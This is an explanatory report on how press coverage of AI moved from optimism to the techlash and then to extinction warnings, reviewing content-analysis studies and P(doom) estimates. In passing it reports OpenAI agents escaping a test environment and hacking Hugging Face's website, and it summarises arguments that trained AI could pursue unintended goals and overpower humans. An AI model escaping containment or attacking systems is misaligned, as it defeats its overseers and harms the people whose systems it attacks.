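# How press coverage of AI turned from optimism to pessimism, and how extinction warnings came to lead the news

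## What is said to have changed, and the terms needed to test it

Press coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of wider coverage of the technology industry, and both have changed since the 1980s. In the 1980s and 1990s, reporters mostly described computers as useful and promising. By the late 2010s, much of the press had become critical of the largest technology companies, a shift commentators call the techlash. In 2023, the press also began reporting warnings, many from people who build AI, that the technology could kill everyone.

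Two examples give an idea of how far coverage has moved. In January 2010, as Apple introduced the iPad, *The Economist* drew Steve Jobs on its cover in robes and a halo, holding the device like a tablet of the law. That December, *Time* named Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg its Person of the Year. In September 2026, television coverage featured Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Coxon had written on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". PBS News Hour opened its broadcast with the story the next day. In Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), a columnist described a "tidal wave" of coverage and listed Coxon's cable interviews, including one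 in which he said it could be "lights out" for humanity.

Contrasts like this one are easy to arrange. Someone arguing that coverage became more favorable could set the anger of May 2010 over Google's Street View cars, which had collected data from private wireless networks, beside any admiring product review from 2026. Testing whether the press really changed requires defining the supposed change more exactly.

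### Three claims that usually travel together

People who describe the change tend to make three claims at once:

- The tone claim: coverage of technology, and of AI in particular, has become less favourable.
- The dominance claim: warnings of extinction have come to lead the news about AI, ahead of its other subjects.
- The influence claim: this coverage changes what the public believes.

The Fox News column is a typical example. The dominance claim is in its headline, where extinction warnings "dominate" the news. The influence claim comes further down, where the columnist writes that "the sheer volume of coverage has fueled the sense of an impending crisis". But the columnist declines to say that most media "have joined the ranks of the doomsayers", and so separates the volume of stories from the attitude of the people writing them.

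Negative coverage of AI and coverage of extinction risk can be very different, as two imaginary stories show. In the first, a local paper reports that a new data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI, will push up electricity bills and drain the town's reservoir. The story is entirely negative about AI but doesn't mention extinction. In the second, a business site reports that a company's engineers fear their next model could overpower humanity. That story is about extinction, but an investor may mainly conclude from it that the company has built something enormously powerful.

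Critics have argued for years that warnings about existential risk can promote the AI industry. An Associated Press report from May 2023, carried by Cheddar, mentioned complaints that AI makers' talk of such risk helped to hype their products. Nature argued in an editorial that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". After Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon, many people read the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of a stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon had denied in advance that the warning was a marketing stunt. Whatever the motive, the number of extinction stories cannot be used as a measure of hostile coverage.

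The influence claim can be false even if the other two are true. Long before extinction became a mainstream subject, Americans were "already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers", as Axios put it, so opinion could have worsened without the warnings. Public opinion may also influence press coverage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggested that Coxon's post spread so widely partly because it reached people who had already turned against the industry because of the fight over data centres.

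### The terms

Tone, or sentiment, is how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards its subject, as scored by a person or a program. The choice of scorer affects the result. For example, a program that only counts gloomy words may mark "AI helps doctors find cancer" as bad news about AI because it contains the word "cancer".

A frame is the angle a story takes on its subject, which makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike left the company amid disputes over safety. Six months earlier, its board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. A reporter could frame these events as a question about dangerous technology or as a quarrel among executives. Lichtenberg writes that much of the public saw the coverage of Altman's firing as "an internal corporate story rather than a societal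 one".

Agenda-setting is the influence of the press on which subjects people think are important, as distinct from their opinions about those subjects. For example, coverage of extinction warnings can lead a reader to count AI among the main issues in an election, even if the reader still finds the warnings absurd.

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Critics and headline writers often call it "AI doom". The term doesn't cover predictions that AI will destroy jobs or flood elections with fakes. The best-known example, from May 2023, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no probability, date or account of how the deaths would happen.

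P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people mean only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. Reporters do not always distinguish between these meanings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, which Axios presents as the chance of human extinction and Lichtenberg as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but that phrase does not necessarily mean that anyone dies. Hubinger gave a more specific estimate, a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade.

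Nobody has a method for calculating these probabilities. The highest estimate that Axios collected was 99.99 per cent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers a number is "just making a wild guess". Someone in an AI laboratory may say 10 per cent to express great uncertainty about something without precedent, but a newspaper reader is more likely to understand it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash.

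Present harms are the damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as bias, misinformation, job loss, surveillance and pollution. The term refers to when the harms occur, not how large they are. The timing matters because much of the argument about extinction coverage is about whether it crowds out these subjects.

### Why some researchers fear extinction, and what sceptics answer

The argument for extinction risk begins with how engineers make AI. They run a procedure over trillions of words that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed at length in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine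 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, possibly ones nobody intended. Evolution, similarly, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and it produced humans who crave ice cream. They argue that if such a system far exceeded people at planning and science, thought thousands of times faster and could copy itself in minutes, it would pursue its own goals efficiently, see little use in keeping humans around, and win any conflict with them, even if it didn't hate anyone. Other researchers worry at least as much about people who might use a very capable AI to design a biological weapon.

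Sceptics dispute different steps in the argument. Kraus objects that AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make corrections. Weaker AI systems might also help researchers control stronger ones. Intelligence is also not the same as power. Tighter security at laboratories, or other AI systems on watch, could stop a hostile machine, and experiments in the physical world take time even for a genius. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing every human would not be easy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system strong enough to do it, and there would be no second attempt. Kraus doubts that the two kinds of system would be so sharply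 divided, but adds that it is too early for the sceptics to declare victory. Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI "vary widely".

### A short timeline

- 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, warns of superintelligent machines "developing weapons we cannot even understand", in a passage that Brookings quotes.
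- 2016 to 2018: The techlash.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: After the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, the signatories of an open letter ask AI laboratories to pause.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google in order to speak freely about the risks. At the end of the month hundreds of researchers and executives, Hinton and Altman among them, sign the one-sentence extinction statement, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The *Daily Mail* leads its front page with it, under the words "wipe out humanity", according to Tomorrow's Papers, a website that collects front pages.
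- October 2023: The *Metro* puts a "doom-laden warning" by Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, on its front page. Sunak had also said that people need not lose sleep over the matter yet, as Tomorrow's Papers notes.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book. In October the *New York Times* runs an essay headed "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", which a media column at Fox News takes up.
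- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns on the 8th. On the 12th Amodei calls for the industry to slow down, as Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported.

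Extinction warnings were front-page news in Britain more than three years before Coxon's post, so any account that dates the whole change to September 2026 starts too late.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Impressions are a poor guide here because they depend so much on who holds them. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen writes that computer scientists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He himself thinks reporters too often take the industry's claims at face value.

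Newspaper archives provide evidence on the tone and dominance claims. In a content analysis, researchers systematically code a sample of texts, by hand or by computer, so that they can count features such as tone or subject. The results show what editors printed, but not who read the articles or believed them. Testing the dominance claim also depends on the choice of denominator. If stories about extinction double while stories about AI triple, extinction makes up a smaller share of AI coverage, even though anyone who follows the subject will have seen more stories about it than before.

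Case histories follow one story from its source to its audience. By Lichtenberg's account, Leike's 2024 resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's more than 100 million, though the two messages were much alike. The argument alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reach. The public mood, the political response and the support from colleagues had all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. Views on X also do not measure press coverage or whether a claim is true. Lichtenberg points out that a warning can spread because people keep meeting it, whether or not it is correct.

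The cleanest evidence on the influence claim comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to randomly assigned groups and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups comes from the texts. But researchers usually measure that difference within minutes, in people who were asked to read the article, whereas ordinary readers skip stories, come across rebuttals and forget what they read.

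Polls that repeat a question over the years detect slow changes in opinion that experiments miss, but they cannot show what caused them. In the months around Coxon's resignation, Americans were also hearing about electricity bills, jobs, and OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes a colleague of Garfinkle's who gives these as reasons why the public was ready to listen. Someone who told a pollster that autumn about a new fear of AI might have been reacting to the extinction headlines, the hacking, or their electricity bill.

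## Technology coverage before and after 2016

Newspapers wrote about computers long before they wrote much about AI, so a test of whether coverage turned pessimistic should begin with the technology industry as a whole. Two studies date that change about twenty years apart. A think tank that coded newspaper articles found the tone growing more negative from the mid-1990s, while a communication researcher who tracked the biggest stories about technology companies dated the change to 2017.

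### A count of 250 newspaper articles

Doug Allen and Daniel Castro wrote *Why So Sad?* (2017) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for policies friendly to innovation. They searched 250 articles published between 1986 and 2013 in the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* for claims about technology's effects on society, mainly in economics, culture and security. They noted whether each claim was favourable and who made it: a company, an official, an academic, a civil society group or the newspaper itself.

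They also classed the articles by overall tone. At the launch event, *Is Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech?*, ITIF reported that 15 articles from 1986, the first year studied, were unequivocally positive about technology, or 60 per cent of those coded. In 2013, the last year, only 4 were, or 16 per cent. The articles of the late 1980s often described new economic opportunities and military advantages. From the mid-1990s, more articles reported that technology was replacing face-to-face contact, damaging the environment, threatening jobs or failing to deliver what its makers had promised.

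Those percentages imply a sample of only 25 articles for each of the two years. If Allen and Castro drew the articles at random, the true share of unequivocally positive coverage could plausibly have been from 41 to 77 per cent in 1986 and from 6 to 35 per cent in 2013. These ranges don't overlap, so the fall between 1986 and 2013 is probably real. It is much less certain when the fall began, because with 25 articles a year, a single article changes the result by four percentage points.

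The decline in unequivocally positive coverage also does not necessarily mean that reporters became hostile. If a reporter covered a new phone in 1988 by quoting only the manufacturer, and another in 2008 by also quoting a privacy group, the later article would no longer be unequivocally positive, but few readers would call it an attack. The trade publication Next TV noted that the report showed more purely negative stories over time, and also more "balanced" ones in the most recent years. Some of the decline may therefore come from reporters who began to seek a second opinion.

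ITIF's best-known figure is the rise in civil society groups' negative claims from 46 to 77 per cent. The think tank has described this figure in two ways. In its press release, ITIF (2017) called it the frequency with which newspapers quoted these groups making critical comments. In a later reply to reporters, it called it the share of the groups' own claims that were negative. If the second description is right, the groups may have appeared in the papers no more often than before and only become more negative. The percentages are also averages, 46 for the 1980s and 1990s and 77 for the years since, so they can't show whether the critics or the coverage changed first.

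Allen and Castro name civil society groups and "attention-seeking scholars" as a main cause of the darker tone. But companies remained the most frequent source of claims about technology, and they made more than twice as many favourable claims as unfavourable ones, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Tech reporting has become more negative* (Roush, 2017).

The other cause they propose is money. Newsrooms had lost staff, reporters had less time to investigate, and alarming stories brought page views. Journalists at the launch event agreed that newsrooms were poorer but rejected the conclusion, arguing that the incentive to report bad news had always existed. Ashley Gold, a technology reporter at *Politico*, said, "'Technology works' is not a news story." Deborah Blum, who directed a science journalism programme at MIT, pointed out that the *Challenger* disaster received more coverage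 than all the earlier successful shuttle missions combined. If they are right, the incentive explains why news is gloomy in general but not why technology news became gloomier. Page views are an especially poor explanation for a change that began in the mid-1990s, when newspapers still depended on print revenue.

Technology might also have become more troublesome. The report mentions this possibility but argues that the dangers had not grown as much as the pessimism. Settling the question would require a separate measure of the harm, not just a count of articles.

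Reporters quickly pointed out who funded the think tank. Gizmodo found in tax records that three trade associations, for cable, wireless and technology companies, had given ITIF about $654,000 between 2011 and 2014. A spokesperson answered that no supporter provided more than a single-digit share of the budget and that donors had no say in the analysis. ITIF complained in *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* that one reporter had spent most of an article on its motives instead of its findings. It denied wanting gentler coverage and asked reporters to check the claims of both technology's critics and its champions more carefully. The funding is a reason for caution about Allen and Castro's preferred explanation, which blames the industry's critics and the press, but it is not evidence that they miscounted.

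The same reply conceded that the sample left out online media, because a consistent comparison over three decades required publications that had existed throughout. The omission probably makes the change look larger than it was for many readers. The gadget sites that appeared in the early 2000s were enthusiastic, and their readers in 2008 saw much more positive coverage than readers of the *Washington Post*'s front section. The New Zealand technology journalist Bennett (2017), in *Journalists too mean to tech companies*, went further and called the whole finding "bonkers", because so many technology stories were thin rewrites of press releases. His main example was *Computerworld New Zealand*, which had once broken news but by then, he wrote, ran only stories that had started in a public relations office. His account is one journalist's impression of the trade press, however, and is weak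 evidence about three American national newspapers.

### The scandals of 2017

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had worked in public relations for technology companies and then as a technology reporter, suspected that technology journalism was soft and driven by publicity. In October 2016 she proposed a study of this at the University of Southern California. She then analysed a full year of coverage, from 2017, and found scandals and investigations throughout. She changed the project, which became the book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (Weiss-Blatt, 2021). The result contradicted her own proposal, so it is hard to argue that she went looking for it.

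She mainly used media-monitoring software from MIT and Harvard to find the peaks in each year's coverage of a large technology company, and then looked at which story had produced each peak. She also interviewed senior public relations executives and journalists from eleven outlets, including the *New York Times*, *Wired* and TechCrunch. The book's content analysis covers the companies' responses to scandals, so her evidence on the coverage itself is mostly about which stories were biggest, and she did not score its tone.

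In a typical year before 2017, technology coverage peaked around product launches, stock market flotations and takeovers. Weiss-Blatt calls this "product journalism". Critical stories appeared in those years too, but they drew so little coverage that she had to search the timeline for them. In 2017, coverage peaked around scandals instead.

She asked her interviewees which story had formed the techlash, and all of them in some way named Donald Trump's election. *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, her article for the technology site Techdirt, describes how this happened. In November 2016 BuzzFeed News published an analysis showing that the most popular fake election stories had outperformed real news on Facebook. Other reporters then asked whether social media had helped Trump win, and later looked into Russian interference. On 1 November 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter all testified before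 Congress, and the three testimonies together alarmed people more than any one would have alone. One interviewee thought there would have been much less negative coverage if Hillary Clinton had become president, partly because people in the industry, most of whom opposed Trump, would not have turned against their own products.

But Weiss-Blatt's data don't support the election as the only cause, and she says so. In February 2017, months before the #MeToo movement, former Uber engineer Susan Fowler published an account of sexual harassment at the company. That same year, hackers stole personal data from the credit agency Equifax, and false stories spread online after the mass shooting in Las Vegas. USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR* adds Apple's admission that it had slowed down older iPhones, and Yahoo's admission that a 2013 breach had affected 3 billion accounts, not 1 billion. A Clinton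 victory would not have prevented most of this. Weiss-Blatt argues that the variety of scandals, at so many companies at once, produced a feeling of "It's enough".

In 2018 reporters revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Weiss-Blatt credits the scandal with widening the argument beyond misinformation to include privacy. It cannot have started the techlash, because coverage had already turned negative by then.

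The last cause she names is the way companies apologised. She compared statements from different firms and scandals and found nearly the same text each time, which she calls the "Tech PR Template for Crises". A company first presented itself as the victim, saying that it had built something good and bad actors had misused it. Then it said that it was deeply sorry, had made steady progress and needed to do better. Finally it listed the steps it was taking and added that "our work will never be done". Critics saw this as an attempt to avoid responsibility, and one journalist suggested that Facebook hire a Chief Apology Officer. Companies apologise only after bad coverage has appeared, so the template can help explain why the criticism lasted, but not why it began.

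The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed were explaining their own behaviour after the event, when "Trump's election changed everything" had become a familiar story in their profession, which weakens their accounts as evidence of what caused the change. The monitoring data also can't show whether a scandal became one of the year's biggest stories because a company behaved worse or because editors had started giving such stories more prominence. Yahoo's breach, for example, was four years old when it became one of the scandals of 2017.

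### Why the dates differ

ITIF's sample ends in 2013, so it could not show a turn in 2017. Weiss-Blatt's method could miss a gradual rise in criticism because it tracks peaks in coverage. If critical articles had grown from a tenth of technology coverage to a third, but none had become the biggest story of the year, her peaks would not have changed.

The two also measured different things. Allen and Castro coded claims about what technology does to people, while Weiss-Blatt followed stories about companies. A newspaper can worry about children's attention spans and still admire Apple, as the American press did in 2010. Pew Research Center's *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) coded 437 technology stories from front pages, news broadcasts and the tops of websites at 52 outlets, over thirteen months from June 2009. It recorded a theme about technology's effects only if the theme took up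 at least a quarter of the story. By that rule, 30 per cent of the stories were positive, 27 per cent were negative, and the rest were straightforward news. The biggest subject was the danger of texting while driving, ahead of the iPhone.

Coverage of the companies was far more favourable. Of the stories about Apple, 42 per cent described it as innovative and superior, and 27 per cent praised its loyal following. The most common complaint, that its products didn't live up to the hype, appeared in 17 per cent. Pew studied little more than a year of coverage, so it could not measure a trend. But its results are what one would expect if ITIF and Weiss-Blatt were both right, with opinion on technology's effects already divided while the press still treated the companies favourably.

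Other evidence places part of the change between the two dates. Watson (2016) interviewed 25 journalists and critics for *Toward a Constructive Technology Criticism*, a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and acknowledges a bias towards New York. She identified two turning points. The first was the iPhone in 2007, which put a computer in ordinary people's pockets. Alexis Madrigal, then editor-in-chief of Fusion, told her that unbroken praise "just stopped working" once readers spent all day with the devices and knew their problems at first hand. The second was in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance and journalists had to ask how far technology companies were complicit. Madrigal said a "general pall came over technology reporting". Journalists then investigated Amazon's labour practices, Google's lobbying and discriminatory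 algorithms.

Watson also describes a change in what counted as a technology story. Matt Buchanan, who had started at the gadget site Gizmodo in 2006, remembered the annual Consumer Electronics Show as "like the fucking Super Bowl". Ten years later, he told her, being sent there was almost a mark of shame. Reporters had moved on to how technology affected labour, policing, housing and politics. Robinson Meyer of *The Atlantic* dated the start of this shift to spring 2012. When a beat expands from product launches to subjects such as warehouse work, a smaller share of its articles will be cheerful, even if the reporters' opinions of technology stay the same.

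Watson published her report in October 2016, the month before the election, and her interviewees already spoke of a turn toward criticism, so hindsight about Trump's victory cannot have influenced them. This counts against the strong version of Weiss-Blatt's headline, though not against her fuller account, in which years of build-up preceded a sudden flip. The build-up was also uneven. Weiss-Blatt notes that technology founders were treated like rock stars in the late 1990s, went "from being God to being a dog" after the dot-com crash, and regained their standing in the mid-2000s.

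### How much of the change is special to technology

Technology coverage could have become more negative only because news in general did. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines using automated labelling with Transformer language models* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines that 47 American outlets published between 2000 and 2019. Negative headlines became more common over the period, as did headlines expressing anger, fear, disgust or sadness, while emotionally neutral headlines became less common.

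A newspaper that treated technology as it treated schools or hospitals would therefore have printed gloomier headlines about it in 2019 than in 2000. ITIF's sample contains only articles about technology, and Weiss-Blatt tracked only technology companies, so neither can show whether the industry fared worse than other subjects. Researchers also can't subtract the general trend from ITIF's figures, because the headline study scored emotion while ITIF coded the claims in articles, and the two overlap only from 2000 to 2013. A proper comparison would use the same method to score technology articles and other articles from the same newspapers and years.

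The general trend explains the slow decline better than it explains the events of 2017. Weiss-Blatt found that data breaches and congressional hearings had replaced product launches as the biggest stories. If headline writers everywhere prefer angrier words, launches will get sharper headlines, but that preference doesn't explain the change in subject.

### Overcorrection or overdue scrutiny

People who accept that coverage changed still disagree about whether it improved. Some of Weiss-Blatt's interviewees thought that a ridiculous utopianism had given way to an equally ridiculous dystopianism. Others said that holding power to account is a journalist's job, and that anyone who calls the change an overcorrection "doesn't understand journalism at all".

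The argument that coverage overcorrected includes an accusation of bad faith. In an endorsement that Weiss-Blatt reproduces in *The emerging tech-backlash*, Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, wrote that journalists blamed internet companies for Trump's rise "rather than examine their own culpability". Weiss-Blatt's own objection is that much techlash coverage portrays technology as pushing society in a bad direction by itself, even though people design the products, choose to use them and can regulate them. She worries that such exaggeration makes it easier for companies to dismiss serious criticism.

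Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist with a master's degree in computer science, gives more specific examples in an essay republished by Nieman Lab. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that LinkedIn had run "social experiments" on 20 million users. LinkedIn had shown users different versions of a feature to see which helped people find jobs. The technique is routine and the *Times* uses it too, as the article acknowledged in its fourth paragraph. The *Washington Post* reported a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot without saying how many miles drivers had covered with it switched on, so readers could not tell whether the system made driving more or less dangerous.

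On the other side, Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic* describes how little critical coverage existed around 2011. Someone looking for news about a new Facebook feature might have ended up on the blog of a person who worked on it. The essay argues that the companies had problems from the beginning and that the press had not reported them. Lee's essay also contains evidence for this view. Elizabeth Holmes appeared on the covers of *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Inc.* before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2015 that the blood tests of her company, Theranos, didn't work.

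Lee's own explanation is that Google, Facebook and Uber stopped being start-ups, which doesn't assume that reporters became hostile. Reporters no longer had a reason to introduce these companies to readers with friendly profiles, and began to cover them like oil and drug companies, mostly when something goes wrong. If he is right, young companies should still get admiring coverage, and some do. Sam Bankman-Fried was on the covers of *Fortune* and *Forbes* before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, about five years into the techlash.

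Measuring tone cannot show whether the shift in coverage was an overcorrection or overdue scrutiny, because the right tone depends on what the companies did. Coverage could also have been too soft in 2010 and too harsh in 2018. Checking particular stories against the facts is more useful, and both the Theranos profiles and the Autopilot story fail that test.

The political commentator Matthew Yglesias alleged on Twitter that the *New York Times* had a top-down direction to be hostile to technology companies, which, if true, would make the change in its coverage partly a matter of policy. The post has since been deleted, and this account of it is a paraphrase by McKenzie, who once worked in communications at the payments company Stripe, on his podcast *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. Piper, then a reporter at Vox, told him that a couple of people who had recently left the *Times* had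 described something similar. They had understood that technology reporters there were meant to find things for which companies needed to be held to account. She thought this went further than a newspaper should.

Piper's account is second-hand, and the former employees are unnamed. She said they might be disgruntled, though she respected their judgment. She also said that current employees had told her they had felt no such pressure and would be outraged if they did. The two accounts could both be true if the practice varied between departments, as she suggested. An instruction at the *Times* could have affected coverage elsewhere, since reporters look to the paper to learn what counts as news, according to Weiss-Blatt's research. But other journalists openly called for tougher coverage. In December 2016 Kara Swisher, the editor of the technology site Recode, said that in the coming year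 journalists would "have to be tougher on everybody".

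## The tone of AI coverage from 1986 to ChatGPT

Reporters who turned against Facebook and Uber during the techlash turned against AI less sharply. Most researchers who studied coverage from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found it largely favourable, though criticism grew from about 2017. They measured tone in different ways, which explains some of their disagreements.

### How researchers measure tone

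In hand coding, people read each article and class it as positive, negative or mixed, following written rules. Two readers may class the same article differently, so researchers usually give several coders the same batch first and check how often they agree. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three graduate students tested the rules on 40 articles and reached an average agreement score of 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The score is adjusted for lucky guesses. With three options to choose from, 0.8 means that two coders gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time.

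Word lists are much faster. A widely used program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) has lists of positive and negative emotion words and calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list, regardless of what the sentences mean. In the headline "AI spots deadly cancer early", a simple list would count two of the five words, "deadly" and "cancer", as negative and none as positive. The headline would therefore score minus 40 per cent, although a human reader would call it good news about AI.

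The article under that headline could easily get a positive score. Suppose it has 400 words, of which 20 are positive ("accurate", "promising", "improve") and 12 are negative. Its score is 5 per cent minus 3 per cent, or plus 2. A study that scored only headlines would count this story as very bad news about AI, while one that scored full texts would count it as mildly good.

Headlines can mislead human coders too. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) cites one from the British newspaper *i*, "Cancer treatment revolution: AI helps doctors outwit disease". The article mentioned only much further down that doctors could not yet use the system. Someone coding the headline would have missed this, and so would many readers, since research the paper cites suggests that more than 40 per cent of news readers never get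 past the headline.

Trained language models learn from examples how words work together, so they are more likely to score the cancer headline correctly. They can also pick up prejudices from those examples. The Inquirer's *Google's AI is already associating ethnic minorities with negative sentiment* (2017) reported that Google's sentiment-scoring tool was biased against words including "gay" and "jew". More recent models are better. *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of news about psychedelic drugs, compared a large language model's scores with those of 29 people. The model's scores were close to the human average and more consistent than the human raters' scores. But the people who studied AI coverage before ChatGPT had to use older tools.

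A program that correctly identifies an article's tone may still misjudge its stance on AI. A cheerful article about residents who persuaded their police force to give up facial recognition would score as positive, although it is hardly favourable to the technology. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism or pessimism about a subject's future, so they paid people to judge it instead.

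### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft collected every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3.

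Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. The newspaper wrote far more about AI after 2009, including more articles of both kinds, but the optimistic ones stayed ahead. The ratings were rough. An article with two neutral votes and one slightly optimistic vote averaged 3.3, which put it in the same category as a very enthusiastic one. The workers also agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. But random mistakes would tend to push the ratio towards one to one, so they are unlikely to have produced the optimistic lead.

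The workers also marked which specific hopes and concerns each paragraph expressed. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of an "AI winter" (a collapse in enthusiasm for the field), and later faded. Worry about jobs rose sharply in the later years, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education became more common.

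Loss of control is the concern that matters most for the later history. Fast and Horvitz gave their raters the example of Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. The share of AI articles that raised this concern more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. In 2009 the *Times* reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to "loss of human control", and in 2015 it discussed Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears.

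This increase is based on only 231 mentions of losing control, which the workers found in fewer than 3 per cent of the paragraphs they read from thirty years of the newspaper. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one worker out of three had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were wrongly included. If the error rate stayed the same over the years, it cannot have caused the increase, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. They also found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was a quirk of one newspaper.

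Worry about losing control of AI was therefore growing well before the extinction warnings of 2023, even though coverage remained mostly hopeful. Someone who measured only the tone of the coverage would have missed this worry, but searching the archive for nothing else would have made the *Times* seem to be turning against AI.

### AI coverage during the techlash

Fast and Horvitz's data end six months before Donald Trump's election, so they cannot show whether coverage of AI also became more negative during the techlash. Several smaller studies cover the next few years.

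In Britain, AI was still mainly a business story in 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting by six mainstream news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* lists its main results. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, on subjects from running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

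Brennen and his colleagues found that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems that companies offered to solve with it, from cancer to coffee delivery. They did not score each article for tone, but an article that only passes on a company's announcement can help the company without praising it. This is close to what Weiss-Blatt called product journalism, and British reporters were still covering AI that way a year after stories about scandals had replaced it in her American data.

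American newspapers gave AI's risks more space. Chuan and her colleagues sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, from a pool in which well over half the articles came from the *New York Times*. In the sample, 53 per cent of articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent mentioned at least one risk. Business was the most common main topic and received the most favourable coverage. Among the articles mainly about business, 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. Company sources appeared in 65 per cent of all the sampled articles, and scientists in 29 per cent.

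The largest change came at the end of the period. Ethics was a topic in 8 per cent of the articles from 2017 and 27 per cent of those from 2018. That is a rise from about 10 articles to 38 in samples of similar size, which is too much to put down to chance. Chuan and her colleagues also counted more negative articles in 2018 than in any earlier year. That finding is weaker because newspapers were publishing more about AI, so the share of negative articles may not have risen.

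*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) looked only at coverage of AI ethics. It used 254 English-language articles from a news database that mentioned AI close to a word such as "moral" or "ethics". They ran from 2014 to October 2018, and about half were from 2018 alone. Of the 254, 55 were critical (they discussed drawbacks and no benefits), 26 were enthusiastic (the reverse) and 173 were balanced or neutral. Critical articles outnumbered enthusiastic ones two to one, the opposite of Fast and Horvitz's result, but journalists usually write about the ethics of a technology because someone sees a problem with it. It is more surprising that only about a fifth of the articles were one-sidedly critical. Even among the 39 that discussed job losses, 33 were balanced or neutral.

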